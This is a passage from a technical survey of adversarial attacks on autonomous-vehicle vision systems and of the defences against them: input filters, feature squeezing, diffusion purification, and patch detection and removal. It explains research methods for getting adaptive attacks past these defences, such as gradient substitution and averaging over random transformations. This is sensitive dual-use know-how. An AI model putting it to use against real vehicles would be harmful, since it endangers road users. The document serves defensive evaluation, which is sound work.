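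The attacks MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested were weak. They computed each attack on a separate network and did not tailor it to the filter or the network under test. They leave adaptive attacks to future work.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, studied an attack that invents signs. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce something like a logo or street art that a detector takes for a particular traffic sign. Only 21% of the people they asked saw a real sign in the pictures. In drives past such pictures, the sign-recognition systems of two production cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. (The 6.67% success rate that Wang, Xie and colleagues measured on production cars was for attacks that hide signs.)

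Ma and colleagues tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, median blurring, added noise and non-local means, which averages pixels that have similar surroundings. At high strength, every filter except bit-depth reduction weakened the attack on the detector YOLOv5, but some attacks still succeeded. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filters are not viable in practice. If a car remembers signs, one successful attack would be enough to make it store a false sign.

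DERAIL, the attack in *Off the Rails*, targets planners that turn camera images directly into a driving path. Its success rate stayed at 100% under three transformations: random colour changes, smoothing and added noise. But in the paper, any drop in the driving score counts as a success. By that standard, even a patch with a random texture succeeded in 42 to 55% of scenarios, depending on the planner, in tests across all the recorded drives.

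The driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, is more informative. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the attack lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.39, and smoothing brought it back to 0.62. Smoothing also cut the share of scenarios with a collision that was the car's fault from 44% to 27%, still far above the 0.9% without an attack. For the other three planners, which belong to one family, no filter raised the score by more than 0.06, and adding noise lowered one planner's score from 0.44 to 0.40. The paper doesn't describe adapting the attack to the filters, so DERAIL appears to have worked despite them without being changed.

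### How an informed attacker gets past a filter

Many strong attacks rely on the gradient, which tells the attacker how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise the network's error. With a filter g in front of the network f, the chain rule of calculus gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x).

Here L is the error, y is the correct label, and J_g(x) describes how the filter's output responds to tiny changes in its input. For bit-depth reduction, J_g(x) is zero almost everywhere, because 100 and 101 both become 96. The whole gradient is then zero, so it gives an attacker no direction to search in. The weakness remains, because a small change can still help the attacker if it crosses a jump like the one between 94 and 98.

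An attacker can get round this by approximating the gradient. The attacker runs the real filter to get the network's output, but uses a smooth substitute for the filter when calculating which way to change the pixels. The simplest substitute returns its input unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation because the filtered image looks much like the original. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mentions another option, a neural network that imitates the filter and has a usable gradient. Either substitute gives the attacker an estimate of which pixels to push across a boundary, and the filter then enlarges those changes.

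Random resizing and padding needs a different answer, because the attacker can't know which size and position the car will draw. The attacker can, however, look for the change δ that works best on average:

max over δ of E_r[L(f(g_r(x + δ)), y)],

where r is one random draw and E_r is the average over all draws. In practice, the attacker estimates this average from a sample. A change that fools the network in nearly every sampled case will probably fool it in the next one too. The extra work takes place before the attack, so it costs the attacker computing time but no speed on the road.

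*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used both methods to break several published defences for image classifiers, including input filters and random resizing. Sticker designers already average over random transformations so that their stickers work from different views. *Off the Rails*, for example, uses random rotation, shifting and scaling for its patches. A filter that resizes the image once more is unlikely to stop the resulting pattern.

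An informed attacker needs to know or guess which filter the car uses, so a secret filter might give some protection, at least until someone takes a car apart and identifies it. None of the driving tests above included an attack that adapted to a filter, so they don't show how much of the improvement in DiffusionDrive, for example, would remain under such an attack.

### Using a filter to raise the alarm

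A filter can also serve as a verifier. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed running the network twice, once on the original image and once on the filtered one, and comparing the answers. The suspicion score is the total difference between them,

s(x) = ‖p(x) − p(g(x))‖₁,

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels. Suppose a clean stop sign gets 0.90 for "stop" and 0.10 for "speed limit", and the filter changes this to 0.88 and 0.12. The score is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If an attacked sign gets 0.20 for "stop" before filtering and 0.70 after, with the rest going to "speed limit", the score is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1. A threshold between these scores separates the two cases. The filter no longer has to restore the correct label. It only has to disturb the attack more than it disturbs a clean image.

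Xu and colleagues combined several filters, including bit-depth reduction and smoothing, into one detector. Against eleven attacks that did not take the defence into account, it caught 98% of manipulated images of handwritten digits and 85% of those in two collections of ordinary photographs. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection rates of 98.8% on the digits and 87.5% on one of the photograph collections against the strongest attacks known at the time. About 5% of clean images triggered false alarms. At that rate, a car camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 90 false alarms a minute, so the system would need to wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting.

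Xu and colleagues, who invented squeezing, were cautious about informed attackers. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they acknowledged that squeezing alone did not reliably restore correct answers, so they concentrated on detection. They offered no guarantee that detection would work against an adaptive attacker either, but argued that their method makes attacks considerably harder because the manipulated input has to produce similar answers before and after filtering.

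*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the combined detector just by making existing attacks stronger, with little visible distortion. This probably works because a stronger attack pushes the image so far into the wrong class that filtering can't bring it back. The classifier then gives the same wrong answer with and without filtering, so the detector's score stays low. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have often bypassed other adversarial-example detectors that looked reliable against fixed attacks, so its final tests include attacks on its own detector.

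Filters can repair many attacked images on one network and fail on another. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on 500 ordinary photographs that they had attacked with FGSM. The best filter for each network restored the correct label for 52% of the attacked images on ResNet50, a standard network, but only 26% and 0.6% on two networks designed for small devices.

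On EfficientNetB0, the network with the worst result, filtering caused nearly a quarter of clean photographs, on average, to lose their correct label. With the stronger median filter, 45% did. Mukta and colleagues think this effect could help detect attacks, because filtering changes many answers for clean images but leaves most answers for attacked ones unchanged.

However, they then recommend the feature-squeezing rule, which raises an alarm when the two answers differ a lot. If their description is right, the images whose answers differ are the clean ones, so the rule would raise false alarms on many clean photographs and miss most attacks. Reversing the rule, so that an unchanged label triggers the alarm, would flag the other three-quarters of the clean photographs.

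Mukta and colleagues counted only how often filtering restored the correct label, so we can't tell from their data how well either rule would work. An attacked image whose label changed from one wrong answer to another counts the same as one whose label didn't change. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, and they acknowledge that the threshold still needs testing, including against attackers who know the rule.

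## Can a damaged image be rebuilt?

A median filter processes a stop sign and a patch of sky in the same way because it has no information about what either should look like. Purification uses a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images, to rebuild the whole image without the manipulation, and the car's detector then runs on the rebuilt image. Researchers have tried several kinds of generative model, and the leading methods now use diffusion models, which many image generators also use.

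### Adding noise, then removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It adds random noise to the image until the noise outweighs the manipulation. A diffusion model then gradually removes the noise, and the result goes to the classifier.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add a known amount of noise to clean images and have the network predict that noise. This training doesn't require attacked images or the classifier the model will protect, so the same model can purify images for different classifiers.

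The noising step follows the formula

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε,

where x_a is the attacked image and ε is random noise, drawn separately for every pixel value. The setting t\* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises. With a common noise schedule, t\* = 0.1 makes α about 0.9. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the noise then typically shifts a value by about 41 steps. An attack that moved each value by at most 8 steps is now small by comparison. The red octagon is still recognisable because it covers many pixels, and the noise raises some of them while lowering others.

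The reverse step starts from this noisy picture. The model estimates the noise, removes a small part of it, and repeats this until t = 0. DiffPure also adds a little randomness along the way, so the same input gives a slightly different result each time.

With too little noise, the attack survives. With too much, the sign disappears and the model fills the gap with something else. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But noise also makes stop signs and speed limit signs more alike, so this result doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt image shows the right sign. A second result limits how far the rebuilt image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

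‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁·√(1/α − 1) + C₂·½·ln(1/α),

where δ is the attacker's change and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Without noise, α is 1 and only the attack remains. As α falls, the other two terms grow, which is the price of purification.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps out of 1,000. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell. The best setting also depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues found that the best noise setting, t\*, was 0.075 for one kind of attack and 0.15 for another, and a car's designers can't know in advance which kind it will face.

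All this reasoning assumes faint changes. Enough noise to drown a bold sticker would drown the sign's lettering too.

### How DiffPure's scores fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, accuracy under attack was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 40.9% with changes of up to 4 steps. DiffPure was also effective against different kinds of attack. When the attack bent the image slightly, DiffPure scored 55.0%, while a network trained against small pixel changes scored 4.8%.

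These scores depended on how well the attacker could calculate the gradient through the whole purifier. Calculating it directly requires storing every denoising step, which quickly fills a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient, but numerical errors can make the result inaccurate.

Lee and Kim instead calculated the gradient directly through a shortened version of the purifier, with fewer and larger denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. They averaged each gradient over 20 runs to deal with the randomness. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8% with theirs. (The 74.4% is higher than DiffPure's published score because it comes from a different attack.) AutoAttack also proved a poor test for a randomised defence.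 When Lee and Kim ran it, DiffPure scored 63.6%, nearly 17 points higher than under their stronger attack.

GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell even further, from 75.6% to 24.1%. It steers the rebuilt image towards the original input to keep more detail, but staying very close to the input also preserves the attack. Without this guidance, its clean accuracy was 87.7% and its robust accuracy was 38.4%. With the strongest guidance that Lee and Kim tried, clean accuracy rose to 93.8% but robust accuracy fell to 6.9%.

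Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure could further improve an adversarially trained network. Lee and Kim found the opposite under their attack, where one such network scored 69.0% by itself and 58.2% behind a purifier. A carmaker therefore can't assume that combining two defences will work better than using one.

Later work has confirmed that these purifiers are hard to test. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness, and proposes an attack designed to overcome all three. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used another network to approximate the gradient did no more damage than random noise. A second attack on diffusion purifiers succeeded, but took two days on two powerful graphics processors. A researcher who tried only the first attack could easily have concluded that the defence was strong.

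*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the simplest substitute attackers use for a filter, a function that returns its input unchanged, fails against a diffusion purifier. The purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so an attacker needs a better gradient, such as the one Lee and Kim calculated.

### Stronger and faster purifiers

Lee and Kim also proposed an improved defence that purifies the image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines the results of ten such runs. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.8% but multiplied the computing time.

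*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses much more noise but only one round of purification. The method pulls the rebuilt image towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input, close enough to preserve the main content without bringing back the attack. The pull has to stop before the last denoising steps. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on until the end, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero because the model rebuilt the attack along with the picture.

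The table gives the lower of each method's two CIFAR-10 scores, one under AutoAttack and one under the repeated-gradient attack that Lee and Kim recommend. The times are for one larger ImageNet photograph on an H100 data-centre processor.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 4.1 s |
| Eight rounds (Lee and Kim) | 90.2% | 55.8% | 47.0 s |
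| NADD (Nguyen and colleagues) | 90.2% | 59.5% | 1.1 s |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 87.5% | 63.4% | No purification |

Purification reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does here, but it's still less robust against this type of attack. Nguyen and colleagues also claim a record of 44.2% on ImageNet, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's method. The two numbers don't show which method is better, because Nguyen and colleagues measured theirs with AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim's comes from the repeated-gradient attack, which had been much more effective against diffusion purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues call for further tests with attacks tailored to their noise and correction steps.

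A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes to rebuild each image. Keeping up with a camera at 30 frames a second would require roughly another thirtyfold speed-up, and the method would have to run on a processor that fits in a car.

Taking fewer denoising steps can make purification faster. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut one purifier from 200 steps to four, which reduced the time to process a 960-by-540-pixel web page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 seconds. They used it to clean pages before a model chose products from the pictures, and tested it with attacks that changed one product photo by up to 64 brightness levels. When attackers didn't know about the purifier, the model chose correctly on 87.5% of attacked pages with the four-step version and 88.3% with the 200-step version. Lin and colleagues also mention other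 purifiers that need only one step.

When the attacker knew about the four-step purifier, the score fell to 57.5%. Adding more noise during purification kept the score at 80.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the four-step version. JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy about as much as the four-step version, and its score fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Purification therefore kept a real advantage over a simple filter, even against an informed attacker. Lin and colleagues treat these scores as upper bounds.

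Lin and colleagues didn't run the informed attack on the 200-step version, so it isn't clear whether the shortcut weakens the defence. Lee and Kim had found that more denoising steps made purifiers more robust. Fewer steps also help the attacker directly, because a short calculation fits in memory and gives an accurate gradient. The same gradient makes a fast purifier easier to test accurately.

### Redeveloping the picture from raw data

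In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2022) rebuild the image without a diffusion model by converting the colour picture back into raw sensor format, where each pixel records only one colour, and then developing it again as a camera would. The idea is that an attack on the finished colour picture is unlikely to match the statistical patterns of real raw data, such as those from sensor noise and the lens.

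A small network F estimates the raw readings from the colour image. Its training includes images with added random noise, so it learns to produce the same clean raw data from a slightly disturbed picture. Two image signal processors then develop the result. G is a neural network that suppresses the attack, and S is ordinary software that preserves fine detail. The output is a weighted average of the two:

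I = 0.7 · G(F(I′)) + 0.3 · S(F(I′)),

where I′ is the attacked image. Zhang, Dong and Heide trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of raw and colour images, mostly street scenes from a smartphone and a professional camera.

On ImageNet, under a standard attack that changed pixel values by up to 4 steps, the classifier reached 66.2% accuracy with this defence. The best of six other input-side defences reached 50.1%, and JPEG compression reached 21.7%. In object detection on everyday photographs, the defence scored 60.2 mAP under the same type of attack, against 47.2 for the best alternative. These comparisons cover only attacked images, so they don't show how much the defence reduces performance on clean ones.

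The raw format seems to matter. When Zhang, Dong and Heide trained the networks on artificial raw data instead of real sensor readings, accuracy under attack fell from 66.2% to 47.3%. It also fell steadily when they converted the picture only partway back, for example to the stage after colour balancing.

In nearly all these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The exception was a test using the smooth-substitute method of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, where Zhang, Dong and Heide's defence had an accuracy of 38.9% and no other defence exceeded 6.4%. Zhang, Dong and Heide modified their defence for this test, so the result doesn't apply directly to the version in the other tests.

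Another reason for caution is that the design includes the conventional processor S partly because an attacker can't calculate a gradient through it, and attackers have often got around that kind of protection. Since F and G are ordinary neural networks, an attacker with copies of both could attack them directly, then check whether the result also works with S included. The history of DiffPure suggests that this test could lower the score considerably.

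If an intruder alters the colour picture after the car's image signal processor has produced it, the original raw readings still exist upstream. Using those readings would be more reliable than estimating them from the altered picture, as this method does, provided the car can protect them. If the manipulation is a sticker on a sign, the raw readings already include it.

### Invented and missing objects

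A purifier fills in what the noise has hidden with whatever its training makes likely. A slightly wrong patch of fur does no harm in a photograph of a single large animal, but in a road scene a few pixels may be the only sign of a pedestrian, and the purifier could replace them with something else.

A simple calculation shows why small objects are at risk. Suppose that an object differs from its background by c brightness steps and covers n pixels. After the noising step, its strength relative to the noise is about

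√α · c · √n / σ,

where σ is the typical size of the noise in brightness steps. With α = 0.9, σ = 41 and c = 40, an object of 20 by 20 pixels scores about 18 and is easy to recover. One of 2 by 2 pixels scores about 1.8, and the noise alone produces a bright spot that strong at roughly 3% of locations. The model therefore has little basis for deciding whether the spot is a distant object or nothing at all. It may remove a real object or turn noise into a false one. Real models also use colour and context, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

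Nguyen and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the denoising path starts in one class and ends in another. In their example images, an older type of diffusion model also lost fine detail, removing the bamboo stick from a picture of a panda at high noise levels and the panda itself at still higher levels. Their own method kept the picture recognisable at those levels, but a few good examples don't show how often it loses something small.

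Many diffusion models work on 256-by-256-pixel images, so a purifier may first have to shrink a larger image, which lowers accuracy further. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on photographs in which a model had to read text. Shrinking the clean photographs for the purifier lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. When they instead purified overlapping tiles at full resolution, the loss was 10.8 points for an average single run and 4.0 points when the system took a vote over 20 runs, which would take about 28 seconds per photograph.

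The same problem would affect road signs. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide appears 10 pixels wide at a distance of 75 metres. If the purifier shrinks the frame from 1,920 pixels across to 256, the sign becomes little more than one pixel wide, and no model can recover its lettering. A purifier that works in tiles avoids this loss but has many more pixels to process.

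A purifier cannot restore evidence that is completely missing. Lin and colleagues tested a model that had to choose the correct product from five, and blanked out the correct product's photo. The model's accuracy was 21.0% without purification and 19.5% with it, about the same as guessing. If glare has wiped out a traffic light, a purifier might fill in a plausible one, but the image contains no information about whether it should be red or green.

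A purifier's randomness adds a problem for video. *Keep It Real* shows three visibly different outputs from one input, and notes that a purifier can make a classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise get right. A tracker may ignore an object that appears in only one frame, but some production cars store a traffic sign after detecting it only briefly. At 30 frames a second, a purifier that added a false sign to one frame in 10,000 would do so about 11 times an hour.

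Standard scores can easily miss objects that purification adds or removes. A pedestrian who occupies 10 by 20 pixels makes up about 0.01% of a 1,920-by-1,080 frame, so a measure of overall similarity hardly changes if that pedestrian disappears. Mean average precision barely changes either. To measure the danger properly, researchers would have to purify clean driving footage and count the objects that appear or disappear, grouped by size and distance.

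None of the purification studies above reports such a count, and only the OpenPilot tests by Chen and colleagues used driving footage. The high stop-sign scores in that study suggest that its diffusion model seldom erased the signs. But the detector looked only for stop signs, so it couldn't have revealed an invented pedestrian or a missing cyclist. The diffusion model also repeatedly pulls the rebuilt image back towards the input. This should help preserve real objects, but it resembles the guidance that made GDMP so weak against an informed attacker, and Chen and colleagues didn't test their method against such an attacker.

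The car could limit the danger by running the detector on both the original and the rebuilt picture, and braking for an obstacle that appears in either. It would then still react to a pedestrian whom the purifier had erased, but it would also brake for any obstacle the purifier had invented. For traffic lights and speed limits, where the two pictures may show contradictory instructions, the car would need other evidence to decide which to follow.

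## Can adversarial patches be found and removed?

A purifier that rebuilds the whole frame can erase or add small objects anywhere in it. An adversarial patch fills only a small part of the frame, so repairing only that part would put much less of the image at risk, if the defence can locate it. Some methods look for a visible cue that distinguishes a patch from ordinary scenery. Another approach covers each possible patch location in turn and compares the network's outputs, so it doesn't need to find the patch first.

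### What gives a patch away

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, look for steep changes between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, their method computes

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²),

where the terms under the root are the squared slopes of the image in the horizontal and vertical directions. (This gradient describes the picture itself, whereas the one that attackers follow describes the network's error.) The method rescales the slopes to values g between 0 and 1, divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and sets g to 0 in every block where its average is 0.1 or less. It then darkens the steep pixels that remain:

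T(x) = x·(1 − λ·g),

with λ·g capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel turns black once g reaches about 0.43. A speckled patch loses most of its pattern, while plain sky or paint stays as it was.

Without an attack, the tested network correctly classified 75.6% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Patches covering 4% of each picture cut accuracy to 0.8%, and smoothing raised it to 69.4%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs to 71.1%.

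The test conditions favoured the defence. The patches sat near the border of each picture, so blackening them rarely obscured the main object. These patches also stop working if they shift slightly, which may be why a simple median filter restored accuracy to 59.8%. The same kind of filter had almost no effect on the less fragile stop-sign stickers that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested.

Naseer and colleagues also tried an informed attacker, using the substitute-gradient method of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The attack succeeded on 18% of images with gradient smoothing, 75% with median filtering and 88% with no defence. But the method relies on the filtered picture looking much like the original, which it doesn't inside a patch that the defence has blackened, so the attack was probably following a poor gradient.

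An informed attacker could choose a patch without steep edges. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put smooth patches on images of stop signs. The attack succeeded 37.5% of the time without a defence and 41.4% of the time with gradient smoothing.

Jedi, another defence, looks for high entropy. As Ma, Aldeen and colleagues explain in *DISPATCH* (2025), it finds entropy peaks in the image and repaints those areas with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. (This is a different team from Ma, Wang and colleagues, who built the DiffSign attack.) Entropy measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

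H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of uniform red has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half red and half white has 1 bit. If a window holds 256 pixels with 256 different values, the entropy is 8 bits.

Entropy ignores how the pixels are arranged, so it can disagree with the gradient cue. A fine black-and-white checkerboard has the steepest edges possible but only 1 bit of entropy. Leaves and gravel can have high entropy without any attack. The smooth stop-sign patches also defeated Jedi, and their success rate rose to 48.3%, perhaps because Jedi repainted useful parts of the sign but not the patch.

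Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a trained segmenter, a network that marks which pixels belong to a patch, rather than a hand-picked cue. It then completes the marked area into a full patch shape and removes it. However, SAC mainly detects patches like those it was designed for. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it cut the success rate of square patches on images of people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but that of rectangular patches only from 68.5% to 63.5%. It made no difference to any of their four stop-sign attacks, and they attribute this to the patches' irregular shapes and realistic textures.

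Other trained patch detectors also do very well on patches they were trained on. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, combined standard image networks with simple classifiers to decide whether a picture contains a patch. Their best combination was right about 99% of the time when the same patch appeared in training and testing. However, the method doesn't locate the patch, and a carmaker can't expect attackers to use one from the training set.

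Their study also suggests that tests on clean photographs understate the threat. With a patch alone, the standard network ResNet-50 classified 60.9% of images correctly. Adding impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the picture, reduced this to 12.5%. The noise itself caused some of that loss, but the attack success rate also rose, from 7.0% to 30.3%. Noise probably also makes patches harder to find, because it adds steep edges and varied pixel values everywhere.

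An attacker can also respond to a trained defence by computing a new patch. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* by alternately retraining a detector on patches and computing new patches against it. When the detector trained only on the latest patch, the later patches did more damage on average than the first. Training on all earlier patches helped, but they conclude that retraining alone is not enough. They studied the detector itself, but a segmenter is also a trained network, so attackers could adapt to it in the same way.

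After finding a patch, a defence still has to choose what to replace it with. The defence PAD picks out areas unrelated to their surroundings and fills them with black. Ma and colleagues show examples in which PAD found the patch correctly, but the detector then reported the black rectangle as an object.

### Regenerating the image and replacing the suspicious part

DisPatch, Ma and colleagues' defence, uses a diffusion model both to find the patch and to repair the area it covers. The model does inpainting, which means it fills in a blanked-out area based on what is visible around it.

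The method lays a 32-by-32 grid over the image and blanks out alternate cells, like the black squares of a checkerboard, for the model to fill in. In a parallel run, the model fills in the other cells while the first set stays visible. Together, the filled-in cells from both runs form an image, Ĩ, in which every pixel comes from the model.

DisPatch then compares each pixel of the original image I with its regenerated version:

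D[i, j] = ‖I[i, j] − Ĩ[i, j]‖₂.

DisPatch measures the distance between each pixel's original and regenerated colours, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. A patch is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model should reproduce it badly and the distance should be large. Ordinary scenery should change less. DisPatch blurs the distances to even out random differences, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort them into two groups, making the values within each group as similar as possible. It treats the high-distance group as suspicious, replaces those pixels with regenerated ones, and leaves the rest unchanged.

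When the diffusion model repaints about half of a large patch, the other half is still in its input. This may be why patch-like patterns sometimes remain in the output. Ma and colleagues say these patterns no longer mislead the detector.

The DisPatch tests against hiding attacks used 288 photographs of people, with a patch on every person, and covered three detectors and three kinds of patch. The tests against creating attacks, which make a detector report something that isn't there, used 873 photographs of real scenes, each containing a printed patch. An untargeted creating attack succeeds if the detector reports any object at the patch. The table gives averages over the detectors and attacks. NutNet, the one defence not yet described, uses an autoencoder to find blocks that don't look like normal image content.

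| Defence | mAP, clean images | mAP, hiding attacks | Success of untargeted creating attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 | 42.4% |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 | 33.7% |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 | 25.0% |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 | 33.8% |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 | 24.8% |

DisPatch has the best average in every column, though its lead over NutNet on creating attacks is negligible. PAD scored 7 points higher than DisPatch in one of the nine hiding tests, and its average recall under attack was slightly higher (68.1% versus DisPatch's 66.7%).

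The 24.8% of attacks that still succeed could be enough to mislead a car that remembers signs, but the photographs don't show whether the same patch would succeed repeatedly during an approach. "Creating" attacks aimed at a particular object were much weaker, succeeding 8.2% of the time without a defence and 1.3% with DisPatch.

Ma and colleagues also filmed a person wearing a printed patch about 30 centimetres square. With one detector, YOLOv3, DisPatch cut attack success from 99% to 20% indoors and from 100% to 26% in outdoor shade. These figures count a person as hidden unless the detector is over 90% confident, which makes the attack look stronger than it would at a normal threshold.

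### How strong was the adaptive attack?

Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the detector and DisPatch. To imitate one, they added a second goal to the computation of the patch,

L = L_attack + α·L_DisPatch,

where L_attack is the original hiding goal and L_DisPatch is the average distance between the patch and its regenerated version. A small distance would help the patch avoid the suspicious group. The setting α controls how much this second goal counts.

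For one type of patch, DisPatch performed about as well against the adaptive attacks as against the ordinary one, with mAP between 90.4 and 90.8 compared with 90.3. But the adaptive patches were much weaker against the undefended detector, where mAP was 49.8 under the ordinary attack and between 76.1 and 85.7 under the adaptive ones. Changes that made a patch easier to regenerate usually made it worse at hiding people, and the search had not converged after 5,000 rounds.

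That could mean that the two goals are incompatible, or that this search was bad at combining them. An attacker only needs the final repaired picture to mislead the detector, even if regeneration changes the patch. A harder test would optimise for that outcome directly, through the diffusion model and the sorting step, and average over the model's randomness. Lee and Kim tested DiffPure in a similar way, and its score fell by more than 27 points. The adaptive tests of DisPatch also covered only YOLOv3 and hiding attacks, so they don't show whether it would stop an informed attacker who wants to make the detector report an object that isn't there.

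DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre processor, while PAD takes over a minute. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4.4 metres in 0.32 seconds, and DisPatch is still about ten times too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second. Ma and colleagues recommend it for reviewing surveillance footage rather than for time-critical driving.

### What happens when there is no patch?

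The sorting step always splits the pixels into two groups, unless they all have exactly the same distance, so it cannot indicate that nothing is suspicious.

DisPatch can alter more of the genuine scenery when there is no attack. Suppose five areas of a clean image have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10. K-means puts the first three in one group and the last two in the other, so DisPatch replaces the last two. If a patch adds two areas at 0.60 and 0.70, those two form the high group, and DisPatch leaves all five ordinary areas unchanged.

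Ma and colleagues argue that such mistakes do little harm because DisPatch replaces the pixels with plausible content instead of deleting them. Their average results mostly support this. On clean images, mAP rose from 93.9% to 95.1%, perhaps because the diffusion model and the detectors were trained on the same image dataset. Average recall fell slightly, from 71.8% to 70.5%.

But the people in these photographs were large compared with a distant road sign. The pixels that a diffusion model reproduces worst end up in the suspicious group, and they are likely to include lettering and small objects. Ma and colleagues saw this problem with a coarser grid, which visibly damaged a person's head and feet and a snowboard in their example. They chose 32 cells per side so that a single cell would rarely cover a whole object.

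On a car camera, even that grid may be too coarse. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, each cell measures about 60 by 34 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is 25 pixels across at 30 metres, so it can fit inside one cell. The model would then have to repaint that cell with none of the sign in its input, and would probably fill it with background. Since background looks very different from a red sign, the sorting step would flag the sign as suspicious and DisPatch would replace it. Ma and colleagues didn't test road signs, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

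A minimum distance, below which the defence replaces nothing, would protect many clean images, but it would bring back the threshold that the sorting step was meant to avoid. It also wouldn't protect the sign in this example.

Other defences also flag a region even when an image has no patch. Naseer and colleagues tested one that alters the area with the most influence on the network's answer. That area is usually the patch in an attacked image, but it is the object itself in a clean one. Accuracy was 67.7% on images with a small patch and 52.8% on clean images.

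### Covering every possible position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches without having to recognise them. It blanks out one part of the image after another, using a set of masks that together cover every position where a patch could be. The defence is certified, meaning there is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer on a given image. Here the limit is one square patch up to a chosen size. The attacker may put anything in it, place it anywhere and know everything about the defence.

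Checking every position separately would take tens of thousands of masks, so the method uses fewer, larger ones. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, it spaces the masks s pixels apart and makes each one m pixels wide:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, then s = 33 and m = 64. The set has 6 × 6 = 36 masks, each 64 pixels square. A patch that sticks out of one mask always fits completely inside another.

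In the first round, the network classifies the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all the answers are the same, the method returns that answer. This usually happens with a clean image, because most objects are still recognisable with a small area missing.

Now suppose that a sticker on a stop sign makes the network answer "speed limit". The mask that covers the sticker restores "stop", but the other 35 images still produce "speed limit", so a majority vote would return the wrong answer. In the second round, the method therefore takes every mask that produced a minority answer and adds each of the 36 masks on top of it. The mask that produced "stop" already hides the sticker, so all the new answers should also be "stop". The method accepts a minority answer only if all its second-round answers agree with it. If no minority answer passes, the method returns the majority answer from the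 first round.

The proof rests on one condition. Take the clean image x with the correct label y, and suppose that the network is right under every pair of masks:

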